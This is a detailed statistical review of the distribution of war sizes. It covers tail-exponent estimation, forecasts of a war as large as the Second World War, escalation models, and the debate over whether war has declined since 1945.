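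The maximum-to-sum plot tests whether a distribution has a finite mean or variance. The analyst adds events one at a time and tracks the largest toll as a share of the total so far. If the mean is finite, this share shrinks toward zero as the list grows. Using squared tolls tests the variance in the same way. In the war data, the share for squared tolls doesn't clearly decline, and the evidence against a finite mean is strongest for tolls scaled to modern population. But the share can shrink very slowly even when the mean is finite, so a few hundred conflicts are too few to establish whether it is. Cirillo and Taleb in any case transform their data to account for world population as the upper limit on any war's toll.

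A third plot uses the Pickands estimator, which compares the k-th, 2k-th and 4k-th largest tolls:

ξ = log₂[(X_k − X_2k) / (X_2k − X_4k)]

The Pickands estimator finds the tail index ξ by comparing two gaps, one between the kth and 2kth largest tolls and one between the 2kth and 4kth. In a power-law tail, halving the rank multiplies the toll by 2^ξ on average, so the first gap should be about 2^ξ times the second. Unlike the Hill estimator, the Pickands estimator also works for thin and bounded tails. But each estimate depends on only three tolls, so it varies sharply as k changes. Cirillo and Taleb looked for a range of k over which the estimate was steady and called 1.5 a good educated guess for ξ, and their maximum likelihood fit then matched it.

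### How precise the estimates are

The standard error of a maximum likelihood exponent a is about a/√n. For the 51 interstate wars it is 0.53/√51, or about 0.07, which is 14% of the exponent. An exact formula for small samples raises it only slightly, to 0.077. Because the exponent is a power, the effect of such an error grows with the distance from the threshold.

The table gives the chance that a war with more than 7,061 battle deaths exceeds various larger sizes. The first three columns of probabilities use the estimated exponent and the values one standard error above and below it. The last column uses a lognormal constructed for comparison, with a median of 194 deaths and σ = 3.6, truncated to exclude wars below the threshold.

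| Battle deaths | Multiple of threshold | a = 0.46 | a = 0.53 | a = 0.60 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 706,100 | 100 | 12% | 8.7% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 2,356 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 0.95% | 0.50% |
| 7.06 billion | 1,000,000 | 0.17% | 0.066% | 0.025% | 0.0004% |

At 100 times the threshold, moving from one standard error below the estimate to one above it changes the chance by a factor of 1.9. At a million times the threshold, the same move changes it by a factor of about 7, and moving from two standard errors below to two above changes it by a factor of nearly 50. A war of that size would kill almost everyone alive in 2015, so the last row is there to show how the error grows and is not a serious forecast.

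The choice of curve matters even more. The lognormal and the power law have the same average logarithm above the threshold, and their predictions for the share of wars below any given size differ by less than five percentage points. Chance alone often produces gaps of ten points between 51 wars and the curve that generated them, and a likelihood-ratio test on 51 wars would usually fail to separate the two curves. Yet under the power law, a war as large as the Second World War is 3.3 times as likely as under the lognormal, and a war with 7 billion deaths is about 165 times as likely.

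The Second World War slightly favors the power law over the lognormal. Under the power law, the chance of at least one war that large among 51 is 57%, compared with 22% under the lognormal. But a single event is weak evidence, particularly when it prompted the question.

The same lognormal shows why an estimate of ξ above 1 doesn't prove that the mean is infinite. A lognormal has a finite mean, and its ξ approaches 0 at extremely high thresholds. But at thresholds low enough to leave usable data, a larger value describes this one better. A formula from Belzile and Davison gives about 2.0 at a threshold of 7,061 deaths, close to the 1.89 estimated from the wars.

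### Recent work on small samples

Lowering the threshold brings in more events but biases the estimate, and several recent papers address this bias. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (Liang and Nolde, 2026) combines a bias correction with empirical likelihood, a method for building confidence intervals without fully specifying the distribution. *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators* (2026) compares estimators designed to reduce the bias.

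Many corrections of this kind need an estimate of how quickly the distribution approaches a power law. Belzile and Davison think this rate is extremely hard to estimate and doubt that analysts can use it with real data. If they are right, these corrections help little with wars, which have the fewest large events and the least certain starting point for the tail.

Much of the theory holds only as samples grow without limit. *Adaptive tail index estimation* (2025) instead seeks guarantees for finite samples. Tests on simulated data tend to use larger samples than historians can supply. *Robust and Smooth Estimation of the Extreme Tail Index* (2025), for example, uses samples of 300 and 1,000, whereas the standard list of interstate wars has only 95 entries.

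Dividing a conflict into shorter periods leaves even fewer events for each fit. *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria* fits power laws to separate periods of two wars and finds lower exponents, meaning heavier tails, around the most severe events. Its authors call their statistical support "lower than desirable" and attribute this to the small number of events and the quality of the reporting. When a period contains few events, a single very deadly one can lower the exponent, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that the nature of the fighting has changed.

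### Carrying the uncertainty into a forecast

A forecast based on a single exponent ignores the chance that the exponent is wrong. The bootstrap can account for this. Clauset and Woodard used it to estimate how likely it was that at least one terrorist attack between 1968 and 2007 would be as large as the attack on New York on September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people in their data. They proceeded as follows:

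1. Remove the New York attack from the list, and draw a new list of the same length from the remaining attacks, with repeats allowed.
2. Fit the tail to the new list.
3. Calculate the chance that at least one attack in a list of that length kills 2,749 people or more.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The average is the estimate, and the middle 90% of the results form a confidence interval.

With the threshold fixed at 10 deaths, the estimate was 30%, with an interval from 20% to 41%. Choosing the threshold anew for each list, which takes into account the uncertainty about where the tail begins, raised the estimate to 35% and more than doubled the width of the interval, which then ran from 18% to 67%. In 15% of the lists the chosen threshold fell to 4 or 5 deaths, and these lists gave much heavier tails.

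Averaging over many fits can also raise the estimate, because an exponent that is too low raises the calculated chance of a huge event by more than an exponent that is too high by the same amount lowers it. In the war example, if the errors in the exponent follow a bell curve with a standard error of 0.07, the average chance of exceeding a million times the threshold is about 1.6 times the chance calculated from a = 0.53 alone.

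The bootstrap can't correct for the wrong kind of curve, because it fits the same kind to every list. Clauset and Woodard therefore repeated the calculation with a lognormal. A likelihood-ratio test found no significant difference between the two curves (p = 0.78), but the lognormal gave such an attack an 11% chance, with an interval from 6% to 17%. That interval doesn't overlap the one from the power law with the same threshold. The largest attack left in the data had killed about 500 people, so both curves extrapolated by a factor of only five or six. Clauset and Woodard reported the results separately, because averaging them could hide the disagreement and make the forecast look more precise than it was.

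## The distribution of war sizes

In the 1940s, Lewis Fry Richardson claimed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, which researchers now call Richardson's law, and that wars break out as a Poisson process. His data on "deadly quarrels" combined wars between states with civil wars and fighting between communities. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (Martelloni, Di Patti and Bardi, 2018) reports that the data cover 315 conflicts from 1820 to 1949, each with more than 300 deaths.

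*The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* points out that Richardson's law implies catastrophic wars are rarer than ordinary ones but not fundamentally different statistically. Forecasts of large wars from the record of smaller ones depend on this.

### The modern test

Clauset's fit to the 51 largest of 95 interstate wars has a tail exponent of 0.53 and supports the first claim (p = 0.78). The 44 smaller wars depart slightly from the curve, and Clauset thinks different processes may produce the larger and smaller wars.

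The evidence for random onsets is weaker. A Poisson process narrowly passed the same kind of simulation test, with a p-value of 0.13 against a cutoff of 0.1. The distribution of gaps between onsets has a visible break at five years, which Clauset attributes to chance. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found a power law in 2,369 gaps between conflicts of the same two states, but this is only indirect evidence about wars because the conflicts include threats and displays of force that never became wars.

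Clauset finds it mysterious that such a simple model fits, because the number of states, the world's population and the weapons available all changed enormously between 1823 and 2003. One explanation he offers is that opposite changes canceled out, with Europe becoming more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. In that case the constant worldwide rate would be a coincidence, and there would be less reason to expect it to last.

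### Why estimates of the exponent differ

Two studies of longer records give different exponents. Cirillo and Taleb estimate an exponent of 0.67 for conflicts since AD 1, with a standard error of about 0.05. Martelloni and his coauthors fitted separate power laws to the middle of the distribution and to its far tail, using the political scientist Peter Brecke's catalog of about 1,200 wars from 1400 to 2000.

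| Study | Period | Events fitted | Method | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 1823–2003 | Interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths | Maximum likelihood, power law | 0.53 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | AD 1–2015 | Conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths | Maximum likelihood, generalized Pareto | 0.67 |
| Cirillo and Taleb, scaled to modern population | AD 1–2015 | Conflicts with more than 145,000 scaled deaths | Maximum likelihood, generalized Pareto | 0.63 |
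| Martelloni and colleagues | 1400–2000 | Middle of the distribution | Least squares, power law | 0.60 |
| Martelloni and colleagues | 1400–2000 | Far tail | Least squares, power law | 1.12 |
| Martelloni and colleagues, per head of world population | 1400–2000 | Whole distribution | Least squares, power law | 0.89 |

Chance could account for the difference between 0.53 and 0.67, which is about one and a half times the combined standard error. Estimates from two independent samples of the same distribution would differ by at least that much about one time in eight. The two studies also count different deaths and have different gaps in their records.

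Cirillo and Taleb's generalized Pareto curve starts out flatter and steepens as death tolls rise, so its exponent of 0.67 applies only to the largest death tolls. If death tolls followed their curve exactly, a pure power law fitted to everything above 25,000 deaths would have an exponent of about 0.48, slightly below Clauset's. So the two results are closer than they look in the table over the range that contains most of the data. They differ more for the largest wars, where Cirillo and Taleb's curve falls faster.

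The far-tail exponent of 1.12 from Martelloni and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the others, because it would give war deaths a finite mean. Their slope nearly doubles between the middle of the distribution and the far tail. A lognormal steepens in this way, and it fitted their unscaled data best, but a power law fitted better after they divided deaths by world population.

But their method makes the figure of 1.12 unreliable. They calculated the share of wars above each multiple of 1,000 deaths and fitted a curve to those shares by least squares. The errors they report imply that the far-tail fit used about 9,400 points, although the whole catalog contains only about 1,200 wars. Most neighboring points therefore describe the same set of wars, so the close fit is weak evidence.

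González-Val (2015), in *War size distribution*, used maximum likelihood to fit distributions to data from two other sources, Correlates of War and UCDP. He found moderate support for a power law and could not reject a lognormal. The studies agree that war sizes have a very heavy tail over the range the records cover well, but they don't establish how fast the tail falls beyond the largest recorded wars.

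### The chance of another war as large as the Second World War

Clauset's estimates are enough for a simple forecast. One new war every 1.91 years makes about 52 in a century. In the record, 51 of 95 wars passed the threshold of 7,061 battle deaths, so about 28 of those 52 should pass it too. The Second World War, with 16,634,907 battle deaths, was 2,356 times as large as the threshold. Hence:

expected number in 100 years = (100/1.91) × (51/95) × 2,356^(−0.53) ≈ 0.46

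chance of at least one = 1 − exp(−0.46) ≈ 37%

The return period is about 220 years. Clauset forecasts a higher risk, with a 43% chance of such a war over a century and one every 161 years on average. *What are the chances of a war that would exterminate most of humankind?* (Bardi, 2019) quotes the original passage, which gives the expected number over a century as 0.62.

Most of the difference probably comes from Clauset's averaging of forecasts over many bootstrap fits, which tends to raise the estimate for very large events. If errors in the exponent follow a bell curve with a standard error of 0.07, averaging raises the expected number from 0.46 to 0.53 and the chance from 37% to 39%. Choosing a new threshold for each sample may explain much of the rest, since it also raised the forecast for terrorism.

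Averaging over the fits also explains why 0.62 expected wars correspond to a 43% chance of at least one, when a single Poisson process with that average would give 46%. Fits under which several wars of this size are likely in a century raise the expected number a great deal, but they can't raise the chance of at least one above 100%.

Clauset's margin of one percentage point on the 43% reflects only random variation in the simulation. Uncertainty about the tail is much larger. In the simple calculation, moving the exponent by one standard error in either direction gives chances from 23% to 55%. The lognormal compared with Clauset's power law in the previous section gives 13%, and the data don't rule it out.

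Counting wars directly gives almost the same central estimate as the fitted curve. The record contains one war this large in 181 years, which implies a 42% chance of at least one in a century. But because the count is only one, the usual 95% interval for that chance runs from about 1% to 95%. Using the data on smaller wars narrows this range considerably, provided the power law is the right curve.

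In Cirillo and Taleb's data, the estimated chance of an extremely deadly war depends heavily on the assumed rate of wars. Under their curve, 0.9% of conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths kill at least 73 million people, their figure for all deaths in the Second World War. That would be about three of the 331 conflicts above the threshold in their data, though only one was that deadly. Spreading those three over the whole period since AD 60, the date of the first conflict on their list, gives a chance of about 14% per century. But 89% of the conflicts on the full list began after 1500. If the same is true of those above the threshold, the rate since 1500 gives a chance of about 40% per century. Older records help estimate the tail, but they omit too many wars to show reliably how often wars begin.

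The political scientist Bear Braumoeller made a similar forecast in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, he put the chance of a war that kills more than 1% of the world's population in battle at about 13% over 100 years, if 50 wars begin per century. In a world of 8 billion people, 1% would be 80 million battle deaths, nearly five times as many as in the Second World War. Clauset's point estimates give about 18% for a war of that size.

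All these forecasts assume a stationary process, which is the point in dispute in the debate over whether war has declined.

### Cascades and accumulated events

A fitted curve describes how unequal wars are in size but doesn't explain why. An explanation matters for forecasting because it could give a reason to expect the pattern to continue, or to stop, for wars larger than any on record.

In *Modeling the size of wars* (2003), the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman proposed an explanation for the distribution of war sizes. He simulated a map of states that compare their strength with their neighbors' and attack when they are strong enough. The winner can take territory. A state fighting on one border has fewer resources for the others, so its other neighbors may attack too, and the war can spread. Technological change gradually lets states use force farther from home, which upsets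 balances of power that had kept the peace.

Most wars in the model stay local, but a few spread widely, and their sizes follow an approximate power law. Cederman compares the process to a pile of sand, where an added grain usually moves only a few others but occasionally starts an avalanche. In his simulations, the power law depends on technological change and on states considering nearby conflicts when they decide whether to fight. The model shows that simple rules can produce Richardson's law, but other rules can produce similar curves, so the match is only weak evidence for this mechanism.

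In *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019) instead study the separate attacks and battles that make up a war. The sizes of these events have tail exponents around 1.5, while published estimates for whole wars are between about 0.5 and 0.7. Estimates for events require some care with entries that combine several incidents. Such entries make up 36% of the UCDP records for Angola's civil war, and removing them raised the p-value for a power law from 0.14 to 0.81.

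To connect the two ranges, Spagat and colleagues simulated 1,000 wars. They drew each war's number of events from a lognormal distribution and its exponent from a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. They then added up the deaths in each war and fitted power laws to the totals in samples of 100 wars. The fitted exponents were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, as in real data. They attribute this to a few wars that have many events and an unusually high share of deadly ones.

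The heavier tail comes from differences between wars, which the simulation assumes are large, and not just from adding events together. If event sizes had the same exponent of 1.5 in every war, and every war had the same number of events, war sizes would also have an exponent of 1.5 far out in the tail. Under the bell curve for exponents, about one war in six has event sizes with no finite mean. Spagat and his coauthors report similar results with other standard deviations, but the simulation does not explain why some wars have so many more events, or so many more deadly ones.

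### Escalation from year to year

A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time, or by escalating. In a 2025 study of escalation, Clauset, Cederman and colleagues found that duration explains only 30% of the variation in the logarithm of size among civil wars and 45% among interstate wars. For example, the conflict between Ethiopia's government and the Oromo Liberation Front had killed about 650 people in 25 years by 2008, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million between 1946 and 1949.

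The study used PRIO's yearly counts of battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. For each pair of consecutive years, it divided the second year's deaths by the first year's to get an escalation factor, λ. A factor of 3 means that deaths tripled, and a factor of 0.5 means that they halved. If x₁ is the number of deaths in the first year, the total for the war is:

X = x₁ × (1 + λ₁ + λ₁λ₂ + λ₁λ₂λ₃ + …)

In a hypothetical war, 1,000 people die in the first year, and the yearly toll is then multiplied by 3, 0.5 and 10 over the next three years. The yearly tolls are 1,000, 3,000, 1,500 and 15,000, for a total of 20,500, compared with 4,000 if the toll had stayed at its initial level. Because each factor multiplies the previous year's toll, one large jump can account for most of a war's deaths, and later jumps start from the higher level.

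The civil-war data contain 1,415 escalation factors. Deaths were about as likely to rise by a given factor as to fall by it, even for factors of 10 or 100. With each further year of war, deaths had about a 10% chance of at least roughly doubling and about a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more. This is hard to reconcile with theories in which fighting reveals each side's strength and so makes a settlement easier, because they predict that wars should tend to wind down.

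When a civil war kills more than about 500 people in a year, the next year's toll tends to be lower, and this tendency grows stronger as the toll rises. Below 500, the recorded toll tends to rise, partly because the data leave out years with fewer than 25 deaths and so miss many declines. Interstate wars with more than 500 deaths a year showed no tendency in either direction.

Clauset and his coauthors suggest that rebels run out of recruits and money sooner than states, which can tax, conscript and bring in allies. They also suggest that a civil war has only one country's population to draw on. Foreign support may make a civil war behave more like an interstate war. In Afghanistan, the fighting killed about 30,000 people a year while the Soviet Union and the United States backed opposite sides, and about 5,000 a year after Soviet forces withdrew.

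### Simulated wars with and without escalation

Clauset and his coauthors compared two simulations to find out whether escalation is needed to explain the sizes of civil wars. In the one without escalation, each simulated war had a first-year death toll and a duration drawn at random from real civil wars, and the first-year toll repeated every year. This produced too few wars with between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths, and the wars were too small for their length. It produced about the right number of very large wars, although in the paper's discussion they write that the model fails to reproduce the largest civil wars. They consider the match for very large wars misleading, because it depends on intense wars repeating their first-year death toll every year, when real ones tend to subside.

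The other version drew a new escalation factor for each year from real wars of similar current intensity. It closely matched the whole distribution of sizes and the relation between size and duration, with no parameters adjusted to improve the fit. The match shows that starting size, duration and random escalation are enough to reproduce the historical distribution. Because the model's inputs came from the same wars it was meant to reproduce, the match doesn't test how well it would predict new ones.

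Simulating interstate wars required more assumptions because only 22 interstate conflicts met the study's criteria, yielding 97 escalation factors. These did not differ significantly from the factors for civil wars (p = 0.16), but a test with so little data could easily have missed a difference. The simulations therefore used the civil war factors, drawn without regard to current intensity so that large wars were as likely to grow as to shrink. They also used the shorter durations of interstate wars and multiplied the first-year death tolls of civil wars by 20.

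The study compared these simulations with Clauset's 95 interstate wars:

| Simulation of interstate wars | Result |
|---|---|
| No escalation, with one-year wars supplying the yearly toll | Too few large wars, and wars too small for their length |
| One escalation factor per year | Close to the record, with somewhat too few of the very largest wars |
| Stronger escalation each year | Close match to sizes, and a good match to durations |
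| One factor per year, with the longer durations of civil wars | Wars too large, but a tail of similar shape |

These results are good evidence that escalation can produce war sizes as unequal as those on record. They are weaker evidence about how fast interstate wars escalate, because the multiplier of 20 and the stronger escalation were chosen to fit interstate wars, and several other settings worked about as well. The paper also describes the stronger escalation in two different ways. The main text multiplies two separate factors each year, while the appendix squares a single factor, which makes extreme jumps more likely.

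The factors may not be fully interchangeable either. In civil wars, deaths rose by an average of 25% from the first year to the second and fell by 15% from the second to the third. The model also doesn't explain the first year's toll, which sets the scale of the whole war and has little connection with a country's population.

Escalation makes a heavy tail plausible but does not determine which curve describes it. Multiplying a war's size by many random factors over a fixed number of years tends to produce a lognormal distribution, as in the random growth of conflicts that González-Val considers. Wars last for different lengths of time, so the simulated distribution is not exactly lognormal and can look like a power law over the recorded range. If large interstate wars are as likely to escalate as to subside, their sizes have no obvious ceiling within that range. The simulations provide no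 evidence about limits that might apply to wars much larger than any on record.

The study also used the model to forecast hypothetical civil wars beginning in 2025 or 2060. It set each first-year toll by multiplying the country's projected population by a death rate drawn from the first years of past civil wars. The most likely totals were around 50,000 battle deaths in China or India and 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria. But most of the simulated wars in each country caused between 1,000 and 1 million deaths, so a civil war in one of the smaller countries could easily be deadlier than one in China.

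## Whether war has declined since 1945

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought an all-out war, although both armed for one. In 1986 the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the years since 1945 the "long peace", and Steven Pinker later presented them in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* as part of a broad decline in violence. Critics reply that if war sizes have a heavy tail, a few quiet decades should occur now and then. The answer affects every base rate for large wars, because the record since 1823 overstates the current risk if that risk fell after 1945, while the decades since 1945 understate it if it did not.

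### What the claim covers

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, point out that Gaddis meant relative peace, in which the superpowers avoided all-out war while limited wars, revolutions and an arms race went on. Claims of a decline can refer to any of four quantities:

- how often wars start
- how large they are once they start
- a person's risk of dying in one
- peace among the great powers

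The frequency and size of wars can change independently, so wars can become rarer but larger. In 2006 Bethany Lacina, Nils Petter Gleditsch and Bruce Russett found that a person's risk of dying in battle had fallen since the Second World War. Critics of the claim that war has declined accept that battle deaths have fallen, but dispute whether the process that generates wars has changed.

Over longer periods, the risk per person has no clear trend. GiveWell's *Has violence declined, when large-scale atrocities are systematically included?*, a blog post from a charity evaluator, adds up deaths from the hundred worst atrocities on record, including wars, slave trades and famines. The yearly toll per 100,000 people was 98 in the thirteenth century, 105 in the seventeenth and 81 in the twentieth, and between 21 and 55 in the other centuries since 1200. These totals are uncertain, since disputed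 estimates for Genghis Khan's conquests make up 90% of the thirteenth-century figure. Averages over whole centuries also would not show a fall after 1945.

Peace among great powers is the hardest of the four to test because there are so few cases. According to Spagat and his coauthors, the historian Azar Gat counts two earlier long peaces among the great powers, both in the nineteenth century and shorter than the present one. Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, quote H. T. Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was steadily declining and cited nearly forty years of peace that had just ended. Both world wars followed within a century. Whether the great powers have been at peace since 1945 also depends on definitions, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea.

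### The case that the record is too short

Clauset tested whether an unchanging process could have produced the long peace. He defined large wars as the top quarter of his 95 interstate wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

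Clauset simulated alternative histories by keeping the real starting years of all 95 wars and giving each war a size drawn at random from the whole list. Of these histories, 62% contained a period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, and about 11% contained a period as violent as 1914–1939. He concludes that the long peace is well within what a stationary process would produce.

The 62% is the chance of such a lull anywhere in the record, and the chance is much lower for one period fixed in advance. If large wars arrive as a Poisson process at their average rate for 1823–2003, a given 64-year period has five or fewer about 15% of the time. At the higher rate of 1823–1939, the figure is 5%, or about 10% after allowing for uncertainty in that rate. These lower figures are more relevant if the end of the Second World War was a natural place to look for a change, and the 62% is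 more relevant if researchers chose it because of the quiet that followed. Both are probably true to some extent.

The simulation also keeps the wars' start dates, so it tests only whether their sizes changed and would not detect a fall in their number.

Clauset then estimated that the peace would have to last about 100 more years to differ significantly from the historical pattern. He simulated new wars after 2003 at the historical rate and compared them with a future in which a large war began every 12.8 years. With no large wars at all after 2003, the difference would have become statistically significant a few decades sooner.

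Cirillo and Taleb make a similar argument from their average gap of 93 years between conflicts with more than 5 million deaths. With gaps that long, sixty years without such a conflict is weak evidence of change. If these conflicts arrived as a Poisson process, a given sixty-year period would have a 52% chance of containing none. When death tolls are scaled to modern population, the average gap falls to 35 years and the chance to 18%. Ancient wars missing from the record lengthen both averages, which makes a modern lull look less surprising than it should.

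Cirillo and Taleb looked for a trend in the 504 conflicts since 1500. They divided the period into intervals and could not reject, at the 10% level, the hypothesis that a conflict was equally likely to fall in any of them. They conclude that humanity has been "as violent as usual", but their findings fit better with their weaker remark that the data are neither for nor against a structural change.

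According to Spagat and his coauthors, Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead*, and Clauset each fitted one power law to wars up to the Second World War and another to later wars, and neither could reject the hypothesis that the two exponents were equal. But this test could easily miss an important change. If 30 of Clauset's 51 wars in the tail came before the change and 21 after it, the difference between the two estimated exponents would have a standard error of about 0.15, so a real difference would need to be about 0.3 to stand out. A rise in the exponent from 0.53 to 0.83 would make a war above the threshold ten times less likely to reach the size of the Second World War, and the test would often fail to detect it.

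### Studies that find a change

In 2020 Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård studied the same 95 wars and concluded that the distribution of war sizes had changed. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (Cunen and Hjort, 2020) summarizes their method. The three researchers fitted a heavy-tailed curve to wars of every size, rather than counting wars above a cutoff, and allowed the curve's three parameters to change at an unknown date. The most likely date was 1950, when the Korean War began, but 1939 and 1965 were also likely candidates. After the change, the median war was smaller and the tail was less heavy.

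This method uses every war, so it draws on more information than Clauset's counts of large wars. But the parameter that sets the tail exponent also shapes the middle of the curve, so a change in the size of ordinary wars can alter the estimated chance of enormous ones. The evidence is therefore stronger for a fall in the size of a typical war than for a thinner tail.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed any number of changes in the distribution of war sizes and did not assume that the distribution followed a particular curve. Their method divides the sequence of wars into segments with different size distributions, and penalizes each extra segment to avoid dividing the sequence too finely. They ran it with two penalties. When the data had no changes, the method tended to produce many false detections with one penalty and usually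 none with the other, so they placed most confidence in changes detected with both.

They applied the method to Correlates of War data on all types of war and to a related list by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch. The clearest changes came around 1910 and 1950, with others around the 1830s and in 1994. They also ran the method on wars between non-state groups as a check, and it found no change. The dates are approximate. In a test on 600 artificial events with one change in the middle, only about a third of the changes reported by the best version of the method were within eight events of the true one. Eight wars span roughly three years of the historical record.

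A change around 1950 means that later wars differ from those of 1910–1950, but not necessarily from those of the nineteenth century. The pattern could equally be four exceptionally violent decades followed by a return to something more normal, and Fagan and colleagues treat the two dates as the start and end of a "great violence". They used only the order of the wars, not the time between them, so their analysis could not detect a slower rate of new wars. They also did not test for gradual decline, which is closer to what Pinker proposed.

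Spagat and van Weezel (2020) considered only 1945 and 1950 as possible dates for a change. They found a shift toward smaller wars from 1950, but only when they measured size as deaths per 100,000 people in the world.

In *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, van Weezel (2020) used Gleditsch's list of 570 civil and interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. For each date from 1859 to 1970, he compared the share of wars above various sizes before that date with an estimate updated on the later wars, then averaged the resulting probabilities of a decline over all the sizes. When he measured size by unadjusted deaths, the average never exceeded 0.37. When he used deaths as a share of world population, it passed 0.66, his threshold for calling a decline likely, from 1940 onward and was highest for 1947.

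The unadjusted figure is slightly too low because one of the nine sizes is 1,000 deaths, the minimum for inclusion in the list. The share of wars above that size is always 100%, so the probability of decline is always zero. Leaving out that size would raise the maximum to about 0.42, still less than an even chance. The comparison also understates any change because the updated estimate combines the later wars with the earlier ones. Van Weezel finds no convincing evidence of a decline in the unadjusted data, but no sign that war has become worse either.

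Measuring war by battle deaths also has problems. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argues that battle deaths exaggerate the decline in fighting because better military medicine now saves many of the wounded who would once have died. Spagat and his coauthors count the lives saved as part of the decline, which is reasonable if the question is how many people wars kill. They add that far fewer soldiers now die of disease, an improvement that counts of battle deaths leave out.

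### A longer list of wars

*After the Hemoclysm* uses a different dataset, Project Mars, compiled by the political scientist Jason Lyall. It contains 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whether or not the two sides were recognized states. It includes many colonial and non-European wars missing from the interstate list in Correlates of War, which has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and none in China until 1884.

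The change reverses the comparison with the nineteenth century. In the Correlates of War list, wars began half as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950, but in Project Mars they began almost twice as often. The yearly number of soldiers killed per 100,000 people was also more than twice as high in the nineteenth century as after 1950, although the absolute number killed was somewhat lower.

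Spagat and colleagues tested whether wars became less frequent after 1950 by assuming that the earlier rate had continued. At that rate, the expected number of wars between 1951 and 2011 was 82, but only 49 took place. The probability of so few was below 0.0001. For wars above the median size of 4,178 deaths, the expected number was about 40 and the actual number was 28. The probability of so few was slightly above 0.03. For the largest quarter of wars, they found no good evidence of a slowdown.

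Dividing the period into three parts gives a clearer picture of what changed:

| Period | New wars per year | Wars with more than 100,000 soldiers killed | Such wars per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1899 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1900–1950 | 1.04 | 7 | 14 |
| 1951–2011 | 0.80 | 4 | 7 |

Much of the fall in the number of wars had already happened by 1950. The slowdown after 1950 is less certain when compared only with 1900–1950 (p = 0.07). Wars that killed more than 100,000 soldiers, however, were about as frequent after 1950 as over the previous 151 years. There were ten in those 151 years, a rate that implies four in the next 61, and four occurred. That was half the rate of 1900–1950 and twice the rate of the nineteenth century.

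Spagat and his coauthors find stronger evidence of a decline after adjusting for population. They find some evidence of a slowdown even among wars that would kill several hundred thousand soldiers at today's world population. They also estimate the probability of a decline with Bayesian methods, which combine prior beliefs with new data. For wars of all sizes, the probability is 91% if the prior beliefs are based on 1800–1950 and 79% if they are based on 1900–1950. Above about 30,000 deaths, the unadjusted results become ambiguous and sometimes point against a decline.

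The study covers only conventional wars, in which organized armies fight direct battles. If some fighting has shifted toward insurgency, that shift may explain part of the slowdown. The list does include wars that mixed the two, such as the Vietnam War. Spagat and his coauthors know of no purely unconventional war that would rank among the ten largest by soldiers killed.

### Battle deaths and the word "anti-war"

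Because there are so few large wars, Cunen and Hjort tried adding another kind of evidence. Some political scientists think battle deaths fell because people came to see war as unacceptable. That change in attitudes should also show up in what people write, so Cunen and Hjort measured how often the word "anti-war" appeared each year in the Google Books collection. Pinker had suggested this kind of analysis to them.

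They looked for a date at which use of the word rose, leaving out the years before 1914, when it was hardly used. The best estimate was 1962, although 1927 and 1971 were also plausible. For each possible date, they then added the log-likelihoods from the word counts and the battle deaths, which gave a combined estimate of 1965. This estimate stayed the same when they gave the word counts a fifth of the weight of the battle deaths.

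The method assumes that a single change, at a single date, affected both books and battle deaths. Cunen and Hjort call this a strong assumption, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Protests against the Vietnam War could have made the word more common without making later wars smaller, and attitudes might change decades before or after wars do. If the dates differ, combining the evidence gives a precise-looking estimate of a shared date that doesn't exist. Cunen and Hjort present the analysis as an illustration of their method, and it adds little to the case for a decline until someone tests the link between the two series.

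### How much the tests could detect

The weight of a finding of no significant decline depends on how often the test would detect a real one. Spagat and his coauthors calculated this for their own test. For wars above the median size, the test would detect a 30% slowdown less than half the time. Even with all wars included, it would usually miss a slowdown of 10 or 20%.

The problem is worse for large wars. At the 1823–1939 rate, Clauset's data should contain 10.4 large wars in the 64 years from 1940. Suppose the true rate had halved, so that the expected number was 5.2. A standard test at the 5% level would reject the old rate only if there were four or fewer wars. That would happen 41% of the time, so the test would miss the halving more often than not. Clauset accepts that the small sample limits his tests and says they can rule out only a dramatic change.

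Spagat's essay *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (Sense About Science USA, 2015) considers how long a peace would have to last to show that the largest wars have become rarer. In its hypothetical example, the average time between wars with at least 10 million deaths rose from 100 years to 500 in 1945. Rejecting the old rate at the 5% level would require 300 years without such a war. Even if the risk had fallen that far, the chance of reaching 2245 without one would be only 55%.

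Much of the dispute is therefore about which hypothesis to keep until the data refute it. Cirillo and Taleb start by assuming no change, because they think people are too quick to build theories on quiet periods. They also argue that when death tolls are heavy-tailed, a single enormous war can refute the claim that such wars no longer happen, but a few quiet decades can't establish it. Records of a long peace also exist only because people survived to write them. Cirillo and Taleb note that nobody would be discussing the decline of war if a nuclear war had broken out in 1960.

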